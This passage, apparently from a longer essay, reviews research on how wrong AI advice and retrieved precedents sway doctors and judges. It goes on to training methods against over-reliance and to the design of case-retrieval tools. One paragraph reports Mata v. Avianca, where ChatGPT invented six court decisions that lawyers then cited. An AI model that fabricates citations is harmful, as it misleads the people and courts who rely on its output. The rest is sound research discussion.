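Other medical experiments have tested the effect of deliberately wrong advice. The ones described here gave clinicians a recommended answer or probabilities, not a past patient, so applying their results to case retrieval is an inference. The ECG experiment by Hatala and colleagues is closer to case retrieval in one way, because a similar past patient misled the residents, but they remembered that patient from a lesson rather than being shown the case by a system.

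In a follow-up with 155 participants, Tschandl and Rinner altered the network's probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis. Participants' accuracy had improved by a median of 9.5% with the genuine probabilities, but it fell by a median of 6.3% with the altered ones. Clinicians at every level of experience were vulnerable. Both figures compare participants with their own unaided answers, so the wrong advice caused the fall.

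*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

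Those gaps can overstate the harm done by wrong advice, because part of each gap may come from the help given by right advice. In the example of 100 decisions, people are right 95% of the time when the old answer is right and 30% when it is wrong, a gap of 65 points. Only 40 of those points come from the tool lowering accuracy where the old answer is wrong. Another 20 come from the tool raising accuracy where the old answer is right, and the other five are there because people were already that much more accurate on those cases without the tool.

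The same caution applies to a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output, diagnosed six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors were given the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

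The doctors who received the errors chose the correct diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger than the average. Because the trial had no group without AI advice, it can't separate the effect of the errors from the effect of losing correct advice.

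Qazi and colleagues also measured participants' reasoning by having three doctors score the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the next steps proposed. The doctors didn't know which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with advice that included errors, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the difference on the other three would be about 28 points.

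Marking a doctor's evidence as well as the diagnosis measures justification better than accuracy alone, because a correct diagnosis with poor evidence loses marks. But if ChatGPT's recommendations included reasons, a doctor could copy them, and an expert might give the copied reasons full marks. Similarly, a doctor using a past case could repeat the reasons in the old record without checking that they apply to the new patient.

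A similar trial in 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a warning would help. All 72 doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of the six cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three other AI models. Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

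The traffic light gave people a cue to be suspicious, as the failed predictions did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. A doctor who saw a red light might have gone back to the patient's symptoms, or might just have rejected the diagnosis. A green light could mislead if the other models had made the same mistake.

Clinicians can also fail to use good advice. In an earlier trial described in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance. An experiment that measures only over-reliance would find no errors in how a doctor used past cases if the doctor never opened one.

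## How far precedents move sentencing decisions

Researchers could mark each answer right or wrong in the experiments on diagnosis, but a prison sentence is harder to mark because the law usually allows a range, and two careful judges can choose different points in it. Researchers have therefore mostly measured how far precedents change a sentence, without knowing whether they improve it. A change alone doesn't prove over-reliance, because the sentences in similar cases are evidence about what the new offender should get.

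### Six precedents and a number

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process*, recruited 94 people in China who had postgraduate training in criminal law or were about to begin it. Eighty-two had passed the national judicial exam. Each participant chose a sentence in four real cases: an injury, a robbery, a rape and a murder. The researchers told them the crime and the relevant law, so they only had to decide the type or length of punishment. The researchers excluded five people who finished in under 30 minutes, because a pilot study had shown that this was too fast for anyone taking the task seriously.

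Participants also saw six precedents for each case. The researchers took a retrieval system's 30 top-ranked past cases and sorted them by sentence into the lightest ten, the middle ten and the harshest ten. A light list had three cases from the lightest ten and three from the middle ten, a harsh list had three from the middle ten and three from the harshest ten, and a mixed list had two from each group. The researchers randomly chose which list each participant saw for each crime. The table gives the average sentence in months and the real court's sentence.

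| Case | Light list | Mixed list | Harsh list | Real court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 6.74 | 5.73 | 7.28 | 7 |
| Robbery | 32.93 | 37.10 | 49.60 | 42 |
| Rape | 30.53 | 34.00 | 38.68 | 39 |
| Murder | 136.53 | 135.08 | 161.45 | 156 |

Compared with mixed lists, harsh lists raised the average sentence by about a year for robbery, nearly five months for rape and more than two years for murder. All three differences were statistically significant (p = 0.024, 0.042 and 0.008, respectively), but only the murder result would remain significant after a strict correction for testing four crimes. The evidence for robbery and rape looks stronger when harsh lists are compared with light ones, with both p-values below 0.005.

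Sentences did not differ significantly between light and mixed lists, and in the injury case they did not differ significantly between any two lists. But the lists differed less than their names suggest, since half of every light or harsh list came from the same middle group. With about 30 people per list, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The paper also reports a p-value of 0.20 for the 1.5-month gap between light and mixed lists for murder. This p-value is far too low to fit the paper's other murder figures, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

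Whether people were right to follow the harsh precedents depends on why those sentences were harsh. Suppose a robber in one precedent got six years because he used a knife, and the new robber had no weapon. Someone who compared the cases would ignore the years added for the knife. If the facts were much the same, the six years would be a good reason to choose a longer sentence. The researchers sorted the precedents by sentence alone, so the harsh lists probably included many offenders who had done something worse. I therefore expect that some of the shift was unjustified, but I can't tell how much from the averages.

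For rape and murder, the average sentence was closer to the real court's after harsh lists of precedents than after mixed lists, but for robbery it was further away. A group that gives longer sentences after reading harsh precedents has therefore not necessarily judged worse, though one court's sentence isn't the correct answer.

The experiment also had no group without precedents, so it can't show whether the mixed lists influenced people's sentencing decisions too, or whether reading precedents made sentences more consistent, which is the main reason courts consult them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most law students have no practical experience of sentencing. A judge who has sentenced hundreds of robbers may rely less on six examples.

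### Milder penalties after harsher precedents

In the injury case, four of the 30 people who saw a mixed list of precedents and six of the 32 who saw a harsh list chose supervision or detention, the mildest penalties available for the crime. Nobody who saw a light list did. If people were simply copying the precedents, these penalties should have appeared with the light lists.

All ten of these participants said in interviews that the retrieved cases had influenced them. Some pointed to circumstances the new case shared with the precedents. Others thought the new case was clearly less serious and reasoned that, since offenders in the retrieved cases had received less than a year in prison, this offender should get something milder than prison. This is the *a fortiori* reasoning that lawyers use, and it requires comparing the new case with the precedents.

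Comparing cases can still lead to a poor decision. Wang and colleagues think these participants went too far, because the mitigating facts allowed a lighter penalty but did not require one. Only ten people were interviewed, and their explanations afterwards may not match how they decided. But their answers suggest that a harsh list may have pushed some people towards a longer sentence and others towards a milder one, which an average would not show. The researchers did not interview the people who gave long robbery sentences, some of whom may have compared the cases just as carefully.

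### Real judges and a single precedent

Experiments with judges have found much weaker effects. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave 299 judges from seven countries up to 55 minutes to decide an appeal in an international criminal case and choose a prison sentence. Each judge received one randomly chosen precedent that went against the defendant, favoured him or strongly favoured him. The precedent's effect was "barely detectable". The researchers estimated that it was smaller than the effects of the defendant's legally irrelevant traits and of a number that served as an anchor for the sentence. *The ICTY Experiment*, a 2018 talk on the project by Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, described the anchor as a meaningless number in a technical explanation of the sentencing task.

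The Chinese judges in this project seem to have responded more strongly. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann 2019; published version 2021) reports on 48 judges from Zhejiang province. They considered an appeal drawn from the real trial of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav general who had supplied an army that committed war crimes in Bosnia. They had to decide whether he was guilty of aiding those crimes even though he had not directed his help specifically at them.

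Two of the precedents were weak. One included a definition that helped the defendant, but the court had not needed that definition to reach its decision. The other went against him, but a judge could distinguish it from this case because it concerned an officer in the same organisation as the perpetrators. The strong precedent matched almost perfectly because it was Perišić's own successful appeal with the names and some facts changed. With the weak precedents, 18 of 21 judges and 14 of 17 upheld the conviction, compared with 4 of 10 with the strong one.

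That difference is large, but it depends on ten judges. The Chinese experiment was also part of the seven-country project, so it is not an independent study that contradicts the larger one. The differences between the three precedents had a p-value of 0.02. If precedents had no effect anywhere, testing seven countries separately would still give about a 13% chance of at least one result that strong. Still, an effect of this size is plausible, since Liu, Klöhn and Spamann had expected such a close match to change nearly every judge's decision.

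Chen and Li (2018), in *The Foundations of Judicial Diffusion in China*, tested a larger group of Chinese judges with a much shorter task. The 407 judges read about a woman who had killed her abusive boyfriend after living with him for three months. The law allowed a lighter sentence for victims of "long-term" abuse. Half the judges also read that a court in Henan had been lenient in a similar case where the couple had lived together for two months.

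Among the judges who answered, 83% of those who knew about the Henan case thought the leniency rule applied, compared with 74% of the others. Those who knew about the case had some justification for following it, because if two months is long enough, three should be too. But the description did not include how severe the abuse in Henan had been, so they could not check whether the two cases were similarly severe. Knowing about the precedent had no detectable effect on the length of the sentences the judges chose.

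### Why the results differ

Wang and colleagues asked participants to give a numerical sentence and showed them six cases with the sentences included. In the seven-country experiment, the precedents concerned a point of law, and the main decision was whether to uphold a conviction. The Henan case in Chen and Li's study had a lenient outcome, but the judges never learned how many years the woman in that case had received.

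Past cases may move sentences mainly when they supply a figure, which can act as an anchor; this would explain these results. The judges in the seven-country experiment responded to a figure even when it had no meaning. However, none of the experiments tested this explanation directly by showing people the same precedents with and without their sentences.

The participants differed too, and the evidence on whether students can stand in for judges is mixed. Chen and Li found that the precedent in their case affected law students about as much as judges. But in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) found that 91 law students followed the law rather than their sympathy for the defendant, while 31 US federal judges did the opposite. Wang and colleagues may therefore have found a larger effect than judges would have shown, though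 anchors seem to affect judges as well.

*Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a review of this research, argues that only fairly realistic experiments, especially those with real judges, are likely to reveal much about real courts. It calls the effect of law in the few direct tests "puzzlingly weak". There is less evidence from working courts, but *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022) found that Wikipedia articles about decided cases, written by law students, influenced judges' behaviour. Making a precedent easier to find may affect decisions even when its legal authority does not.

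### When the reasons leave out the precedent

Only 14 of the 48 Chinese judges mentioned the precedent in their written reasons. Eight said they followed it and six declined to follow it. Among the judges who didn't mention it, the gap between the strong and weak precedents was about as large as in the whole group. On average, the judges spent 2.9 minutes on the precedent and 0.8 minutes on the statute.

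American judges did the opposite in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), discussing the precedent in their reasons although it had no detectable effect on their decisions. The rate at which they upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between a sympathetic and an unsympathetic defendant, but their reasons did not mention the defendants' characteristics. A judge's written reasons can therefore omit a precedent that mattered or discuss one that had no detectable effect.

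Chinese judges had an obvious reason not to mention the earlier decisions they used, because the Supreme People's Court had told them not to cite such decisions as the basis for a judgment. The exceptions are Guiding Cases, which the court selects and edits for other courts to follow, but judges often didn't name these either. Chen and Li describe a 2014 survey in which 57 judges said they had considered Guiding Cases when deciding a case. Thirty-two had neither identified nor quoted them, and the other 25 had quoted or paraphrased them without naming the source.

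A judge who doesn't cite a precedent may still have compared it carefully with the new case, but nobody else can check the comparison. If a judge lengthens a sentence because of an earlier robbery case and never mentions it, the defence lawyer can't point out that the earlier robber had a knife and the defendant didn't, and an appeal court can't consider the difference. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann add that unstated precedents put poorer litigants at a disadvantage, because it takes a specialised lawyer to recognise the pattern and use it.

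### China's rules on similar cases

China now requires judges to look for precedents in many cases and to record some of what they find. Wang and colleagues write that all judges must submit retrieved cases before a final decision, but the national rule in force when their paper appeared was narrower. According to Xu, in *Rethinking China's Emerging Case Law System*, an opinion that took effect on 31 July 2020 requires a search in four situations:

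- a court's adjudication committee or a meeting of its judges will discuss the case
- the law provides no clear rule, or courts have not applied one uniformly
- a court president or division head asks for a search as part of their supervision
- a search is necessary for some other reason

Some courts went further. The law firm Han Kun notes that Beijing's high court required a search in all ordinary civil cases.

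The opinion ranks similar cases in four tiers: Guiding Cases, cases from the Supreme People's Court, cases from the provincial high court, and cases from the judge's own court and the court directly above it. Judges must follow a relevant Guiding Case and may use the others for reference. Once they find a similar case in one tier, they can stop searching. This saves time, but they may never see a similar case with a different answer.

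According to Han Kun's English summary, the rules require the judge to compare the retrieved cases with the new one to decide whether they are really similar. People tend to skip this step. When a search is mandatory, the judge must also file a report on the search method, the main points of the similar cases and the issues in dispute. A supervisor can check this report, though a judge could write it after making up their mind.

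In May 2024, China's Supreme People's Court extended judges' duty to search past cases. National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation* (2024) reports that judges must search a new database of approved cases and rule in line with similar ones. Zhou, Si and colleagues (2024), of the court's research staff, describe a slightly looser duty in *人民法院案例库若干重要问题解读*. They write that judges must search the database when hearing cases, apply the statutes and official interpretations strictly, and refer to similar cases.

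The new rules also require judges to say in their reasons whether they followed a database case, according to Han Xiaoan's *The Procedure and Method for Judges to Respond to Similar Cases* (2024). Judges can respond less formally to other similar cases that a party submits, for example by explaining their view to the parties. Parties submit these other cases most often, so many comparisons may still never appear in a judgment.

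### A real case can still be the wrong one

Lawyers who use AI tools sometimes don't check that a precedent exists. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited six decisions ChatGPT had invented.

Anyone with access to a reliable legal database can catch an invented case by looking it up, but that search won't show whether a real case fits the new one. The precedents that Wang and colleagues showed their participants were all real, so every one would have passed a perfect citation check, whether or not it fitted.

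## Teaching people to justify an old answer

Law students and trainee mediators learn to argue from past cases. Kolodner noted in 1992 that other professionals, such as doctors, car mechanics and managers, also reason from past cases but get no such training. She hoped that research on case-based reasoning would show which parts of it people find hard, so that teachers could concentrate on those. Justifying an old answer was one of the parts she named.

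Researchers could test her idea directly by teaching one group to justify old answers, leaving another group untaught, and giving both a retrieval tool that sometimes finds a misleading case. The evidence below is less direct because it comes from physics lessons, medical training and simulated control rooms, where people had either no computer aid or one that recommended an answer without showing a past case.

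### Explaining worked examples to oneself

Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989), in *Self-explanations*, studied eight students who were learning mechanics from a textbook. The students thought aloud as they read worked examples and then solved problems on their own. The good students explained the examples to themselves, particularly the conditions under which each step applies.

Suppose a worked example treats the tension in a rope as equal on both sides of a pulley. If the pulley in the next problem is heavy, a student who copies that step will get the answer wrong, while one who has worked out that the step assumes a weightless, frictionless pulley will notice that it no longer applies. Checking that assumption is justification in Kolodner's sense, and the pulley's weight is the decisive feature.

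The study is weak evidence that teaching students to explain examples helps them, because the good students explained the examples without anyone telling them to. They may have explained more because they already understood more, in which case telling weaker students to do the same might not help them much.

### Going back over a diagnosis

Medical researchers have tested a more structured method, in which doctors revisit a diagnosis by going through the findings again. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, tested it with 36 residents in Rotterdam. The residents first evaluated the diagnoses of six patients described on paper. They then quickly diagnosed eight new patients, four of whom resembled earlier patients but had a different disease. Finally, they used the reflective method to diagnose those four again.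 The table gives the average number of correct diagnoses out of four.

| | First-year residents | Second-year residents |
|---|---|---|
| Patients unlike the earlier ones, quick diagnosis | 1.42 | 2.19 |
| Patients resembling earlier ones, quick diagnosis | 2.03 | 1.55 |
| The same patients after reflection | 2.31 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents were less accurate in diagnosing patients who resembled earlier ones, and they often gave the earlier patient's diagnosis. Reflection recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy they had lost. The first-year residents were not misled. This fits Hatala and colleagues' finding that a misleading earlier patient hurt residents but not students.

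Some of the improvement may have come just from looking at the patients a second time, since no group took a second look without reflecting. The first-year residents improved too, although the earlier patients had not misled them, so reflection may help with hard cases in general.

An earlier case can mislead a doctor even if it is only a written description of a disease. Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues (2014), in *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, asked 38 residents to read a Wikipedia entry about a disease. Six hours later, the residents scored 0.56 out of 1 on patients who superficially resembled that disease and 0.70 on patients who resembled a disease they had not read about. Someone who reads a stored case on a screen is in much the same position.

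Reflection doesn't always make diagnoses more accurate. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) tested 186 students on four written cases each. One group wrote down the first diagnosis that came to mind. The others did the same, then listed either two or six alternatives, with evidence for and against each diagnosis, before making a final choice. Their final diagnoses were right 42% of the time with two alternatives and 41% with six, compared with 47% for the group that gave only a first impression. These differences were not statistically significant.

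When students changed their minds, they corrected 30 wrong diagnoses but abandoned 40 right ones. With past cases, rejecting an old answer that is right for the new case would be under-reliance.

Lambe and colleagues suggest that students gain little because they already reason slowly and analytically, even when asked for a first impression. Their students also hadn't seen a misleading case immediately beforehand, so reflection had no particular error to correct. The two experiments are therefore compatible, since reflection may mainly help people who have just jumped to a familiar answer.

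### Learning what separates look-alikes

In both experiments, people reflected on the case in front of them. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) tested whether doctors could instead prepare in advance. Ninety-one residents at eight Brazilian hospitals spent two hours on a comparison exercise. Some practised on diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea and others on diseases that cause jaundice.

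For each patient, a resident wrote down the most likely diagnosis and then compared it with the alternatives by

1. listing findings for and against the first diagnosis, and findings it should have produced but which were absent
2. doing the same for each alternative
3. rating how likely each diagnosis was
4. underlining findings that several of the diagnoses shared and circling those that belonged to only one
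5. listing the findings that best told the diagnoses apart.

The residents then compared their work with tables that four experts had filled in, and marked the distinguishing findings they had missed.

A week later, the researchers tested whether an earlier case would mislead the residents. Each resident read about a patient with either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis, then diagnosed six new patients. Three of these looked like inflammatory bowel disease and three like hepatitis, but all had something else. The table gives average accuracy from 0 to 1, grouped by the diseases the residents had practised on.

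| | Had just read about a look-alike | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Practised on these diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Practised on the other diseases | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The look-alike reduced accuracy only on diseases that residents had not practised. Residents who had not practised these diseases gave the look-alike's diagnosis to an average of 0.60 of the three patients, compared with 0.30 among residents who had.

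Everyone in this experiment had done the same kind of exercise. If it had taught a general habit of comparing cases, practice on jaundice should have protected residents from a misleading case of diarrhoea, but it apparently didn't. Knowing which findings separate one disease from another did protect them. Mamede and colleagues also report that courses on reasoning and its pitfalls made doctors more aware of bias but mostly didn't change how well they diagnosed.

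This suggests that people can be trained for a particular case library, but that one course may not work for all libraries. A hospital could look for pairs of diseases that its retrieval tool tends to confuse and have doctors practise on those. The researchers tested the effect only once, after a week, and they think doctors would need repeated practice to keep it. They also gave the residents all the facts they needed. In a clinic, a doctor has to find those facts, and a wrong first diagnosis can stop the doctor from looking.

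### Letting people see the tool fail

Researchers studying automation have instead let people see a machine make mistakes before they depend on it. For *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) trained 88 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault, and the students could check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid was imperfect and told them to always check its diagnoses.

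At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Among students who had never seen it fail, 9 of 44 accepted the diagnosis, compared with 2 of 44 among those who had seen one wrong diagnosis earlier in the session. Students therefore seem to have learned something from a single failure that they had not learned from the warning. Those who had seen a failure also trusted the aid less and checked slightly more of the relevant information while it was working properly (97.4% compared with 92.0%).

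People who see an aid fail in one way may learn to guard only against that kind of failure. In a similar simulation in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) exposed some students to two faults that the aid failed to report. The next time the aid missed a fault, 18% of those students missed it too, compared with 80% of students who had only been told that the aid could fail. But when the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all the students followed it, with little difference between the two groups.

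A retrieval tool can fail in similar ways, by missing a relevant past case or by finding one that only looks relevant. If the result carries over, trainers should demonstrate both failures, because a doctor who has seen the tool miss a case may still accept the next one it finds without checking that it applies.

Trainers would also have to make sure people compare the facts they look up. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Most of those five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. A doctor could likewise open a past patient's record and the new patient's test results without noticing that they conflict.

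Some medical writers now recommend this kind of training. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, suggests simulations in which the AI deliberately gives wrong recommendations, along with an independent first assessment and a structured search for contradictions. The proposals are sensible, but the review does not test them.

General training in AI may not be enough. The doctors in the Pakistani ChatGPT trial had 20 hours of it, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. But the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

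### Warnings and responsibility

Showing people a failure takes time to arrange, and a good explanation might have some of the same effect. Skitka tested this in a second experiment with the flight simulation described earlier, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. One group was told that they could check the aid's directives, and a second group was told that they must. A third group was also told that they must, and learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them.

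| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 |
| "You must check" | 3.31 |
| "You must check", with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a statistically significant difference; an order to check, an on-screen reminder and a second crew member did not. The explanation was quick and cheap, but students who heard it still followed more than two in every six wrong directives and missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

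The tasks were very different, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the failure of courses on diagnostic reasoning. Skitka's students could see that a directive was wrong just by looking at a gauge, so they mainly needed to know that they should look. A doctor who looks carefully at a patient still has to know which findings matter. Comparing a past case with a new one is usually more like the doctor's task.

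Holding people accountable for their decisions might also help. In their study of pilots, which described automation bias as a shortcut, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable made no significant difference to performance. When they reanalyzed the results, the pilots' own sense of accountability seemed to matter more. In Skitka's first experiment, too, students who thought the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

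The two findings suggest that a manager can't make people feel responsible just by announcing that someone will review their decisions. They don't show that feeling responsible prevents errors, since careful people may both feel more responsible and check more.

### A short exercise

A trainer could combine the more promising parts of this research in an exercise that takes a few minutes per case. Before using an old answer, the learner writes down

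1. why the old answer was right
2. which of those reasons are also true of the new case
3. the most important difference between the cases
4. a fact that would reverse the answer
5. whether to accept the old answer, adapt it or reject it.

The first two steps resemble what the good physics students did unprompted. The third comes from the Brazilian comparison exercise, and the fourth from the way HYPO and judges test a precedent by changing its facts. None of the experiments described here tested the combination, so it remains a proposal, though a reasonable one.

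Suppose a 31-year-old woman has had diarrhoea for four months, has lost weight and is anaemic. Her doctor's retrieval tool finds a 29-year-old woman with the same three problems, who had Crohn's disease, a form of inflammatory bowel disease, and improved on steroids. Both patients are invented, but the resemblance is realistic, because Mamede and colleagues used inflammatory bowel disease as the misleading case for coeliac disease, in which gluten damages the small intestine.

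At the first step, the doctor might start to write that the earlier patient had diarrhoea, weight loss and anaemia. The tool retrieved her case for those reasons, but many illnesses cause all three. Further down the record, the doctor finds the evidence that settled the diagnosis. A camera examination showed patches of ulcers in the bowel, and tissue samples confirmed Crohn's disease.

At the second step, the doctor notices that none of this is known to be true of the new patient. Nobody has examined her bowel, and a stool test showed no sign of inflammation.

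The doctor chooses an itchy, blistering rash on the new patient's elbows as the most important difference, rather than the two-year age gap. The earlier record doesn't mention a rash, and this kind often occurs with coeliac disease. For the fourth step, the doctor therefore notes that a positive blood test for coeliac antibodies, confirmed by a sample from the small intestine, would reverse the answer. If the tests instead found ulcers like the earlier patient's, Crohn's disease would again be the likely diagnosis.

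The doctor therefore rejects the old answer for now and orders the blood test. The test is positive, the sample confirms coeliac disease, and the patient needs a gluten-free diet instead of steroids. If the patient had Crohn's disease and diabetes instead, the doctor could adapt the old answer by keeping the diagnosis but choosing another drug, because steroids can make diabetes worse.

The exercise is also useful when someone can't complete it. If the earlier record had listed only symptoms, a diagnosis and a treatment, the doctor would have had nothing to write at the first step. The past case would then justify considering Crohn's disease but not diagnosing it.

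A course should include many past cases whose answers fit the new case. If the old answer is wrong in every practice case, learners can get full marks by always rejecting it, and they may keep doing so at work. Learners also need to see an expert's version afterwards, as the Brazilian residents did. Otherwise, someone who wrongly chose the age gap as the most important difference would never find out about the mistake.

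### Where the exercise can fail

A doctor who doesn't know that the rash goes with coeliac disease could complete every step and still diagnose Crohn's disease. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) measured this kind of knowledge in 62 residents. After diagnosing a set of patients, the residents saw a series of findings and had two seconds to decide whether each one belonged to a given disease. The researchers then split the residents into halves by how well they recognised the findings that separate similar diseases.

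Participants diagnosed four patients who resembled ones they had just read about. The more knowledgeable half gave the earlier diagnosis 0.35 times on average, compared with 0.97 times for the less knowledgeable half. Both halves spent about 80 seconds on each of these patients and had similar years of practice, so neither thinking time nor experience explains the difference.

The researchers did not assign that knowledge at random, so the more knowledgeable residents may have differed in other ways. But the Brazilian experiment, which assigned practice at random, points to the same conclusion. For people who lack the knowledge, the exercise may work better for learning the subject, with an expert's answers for comparison, than as a safeguard in real decisions.

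Learners may also master the steps without benefiting from them. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, residents learned a reflection procedure by explaining it on video. In 11 of the 17 videos analysed, residents described it perfectly. But in a later test of 56 residents, those who had learned the procedure this way diagnosed no more accurately than a control group. A trainer who asks learners to recite the five steps would therefore learn very little about how they will handle the next patient.

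Finally, people can choose an answer first and write the reasons afterwards. They may then list mostly similarities, as people did in the experiments by Sieck and colleagues. The students in the experiment by Lambe and colleagues had to list evidence against their first diagnosis as well as for it, but that did not solve the problem. They wrote the right diagnosis somewhere on the page about 70% of the time but chose it only about 40% of the time.

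The fourth step offers some protection if the learner names a checkable fact and then checks it. The doctor could have written a persuasive paragraph for Crohn's disease, but the blood test would still have come back positive. The step works less well in law or sentencing, where a dispute may be about how much a known fact matters, which no test will settle.

In an editorial on the Rotterdam experiment, reported by Reuters Health (2010), the physicians Stephen Pauker and John Wong objected that the researchers had not considered how long reflection takes. They thought reflection an essential skill but wrote that doctors must apply it "selectively to be practical". Practising on look-alikes in advance partly avoids this objection, because the residents in Brazil spent their two hours before the patients arrived and had no extra steps to follow when diagnosing them.

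## Choosing which past cases to show, and what to show about them

Even someone who knows how to justify reusing an old answer needs facts about the past case, and the designer of a retrieval tool decides which ones to show. If the tool shows a host only the name of a dish and a note that everyone liked it, she can't compare the earlier guest list with her own.

Dutta, Wierenga and Dalebout (1997), in *Case-Based Reasoning Systems*, divided these tools into three types. Conventional systems retrieve a case and adapt it to produce an answer, which the user only accepts or rejects. Decision-aiding systems inform the decision, mostly by finding cases for the user to interpret. Stimulative systems try to teach the user something about the problem, for example by replaying how somebody tackled a related one or by asking why the user gave one criterion so much weight. CASEY belongs to the first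 type and CLAVIER to the second, while only one system came close to the third.

Dutta and colleagues expected automation to suit well-structured problems with little uncertainty, and the other two types to suit less structured, more uncertain ones, though they wanted more evidence for this. They also suggested that a medical system might automate diagnosis for naive users and inform experienced ones. Naive users, who are least able to recognise a wrong diagnosis, would then have the least material for checking it. Many newer tools, which use a language model to write an answer from retrieved cases, are conventional in this sense if they show the user little besides the answer.

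### Battle Planner

Battle Planner, the training tool for student commanders, is of the decision-aiding type. It searched about 600 battles for those that resembled both the user's situation and the user's plan. The user therefore had an answer before seeing the past cases and used them to test it.

In Kolodner's sample session, a user planning a defence runs a search and finds nine battles that the attacker won. The user studies why similar plans failed, changes the defence and searches again with the new plan. According to Dutta and colleagues, users repeated this until they found nothing more of use in the retrieved battles.

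Nine failed defences give the user reason to ask what went wrong and whether the new plan has the same weakness, whereas one successful defence would have given the user something to copy. If most of the nine defenders had kept no troops in reserve, the user could add a reserve, and the second search would then find defenders who had one. If those defenders mostly won, the reserve may have been decisive, though they may also have had more troops.

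The display should also give the total number of similar battles, because nine defeats in ten battles is a much worse record than nine in fifty. Repeated searching can also mislead. If a plan has an even chance of success and a search finds five battles, at least four will be victories about 19% of the time. If a student tries five such plans and each search returns different battles, the chance that at least one plan shows four or more victories is about 65%.

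Dutta and colleagues criticised Battle Planner for a different reason. It could help explain why a plan worked, but it kept no record of how the commander had arrived at it. Without that record, a student with no reinforcements coming might copy a commander who held a bridge only because he expected reinforcements by evening. The support specialists at Digital Equipment Corporation benefited from records of this kind, since their notes included the tests that had confirmed each cause.

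### What each addition lets a user check

The host's dinners show what different displays would allow her to find out.

| What the display adds | What the host could learn |
|---|---|
| Several past dinners | Whether guests liked the tart more than once |
| A dinner with a different answer | That she served curry when a guest couldn't have milk |
| A failure | That Anne refused a fish served with its head on |
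| The outcome | That the vegetarians enjoyed the tart |
| The reasons for the choice | That she chose the tart because it had no meat and tomatoes were in season |
| A table of matches and differences | That Elana is allergic to milk and the old record doesn't mention allergies |
| A notice that no stored case is close | That she has never cooked for anyone with this combination of allergies |

A good outcome shows that the tart suited the earlier guests, but the host needs the reasons for choosing it, or the recipe, to judge whether it will suit Elana.

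Some tools summarise many past cases. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, built several screens for doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One screen showed how often doctors had chosen a given plan for similar patients. That figure shows how common the plan is, which may reassure a doctor or prompt a second thought, but not whether those patients recovered or why their doctors chose it.

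When 25 physicians thought aloud while using the screens, some kinds of information helped them resolve contradictions, for example, and others led them to consider alternatives. Sivaraman and colleagues argue that designers should examine these effects as well as whether people accept a recommendation.

### Cases near the boundary

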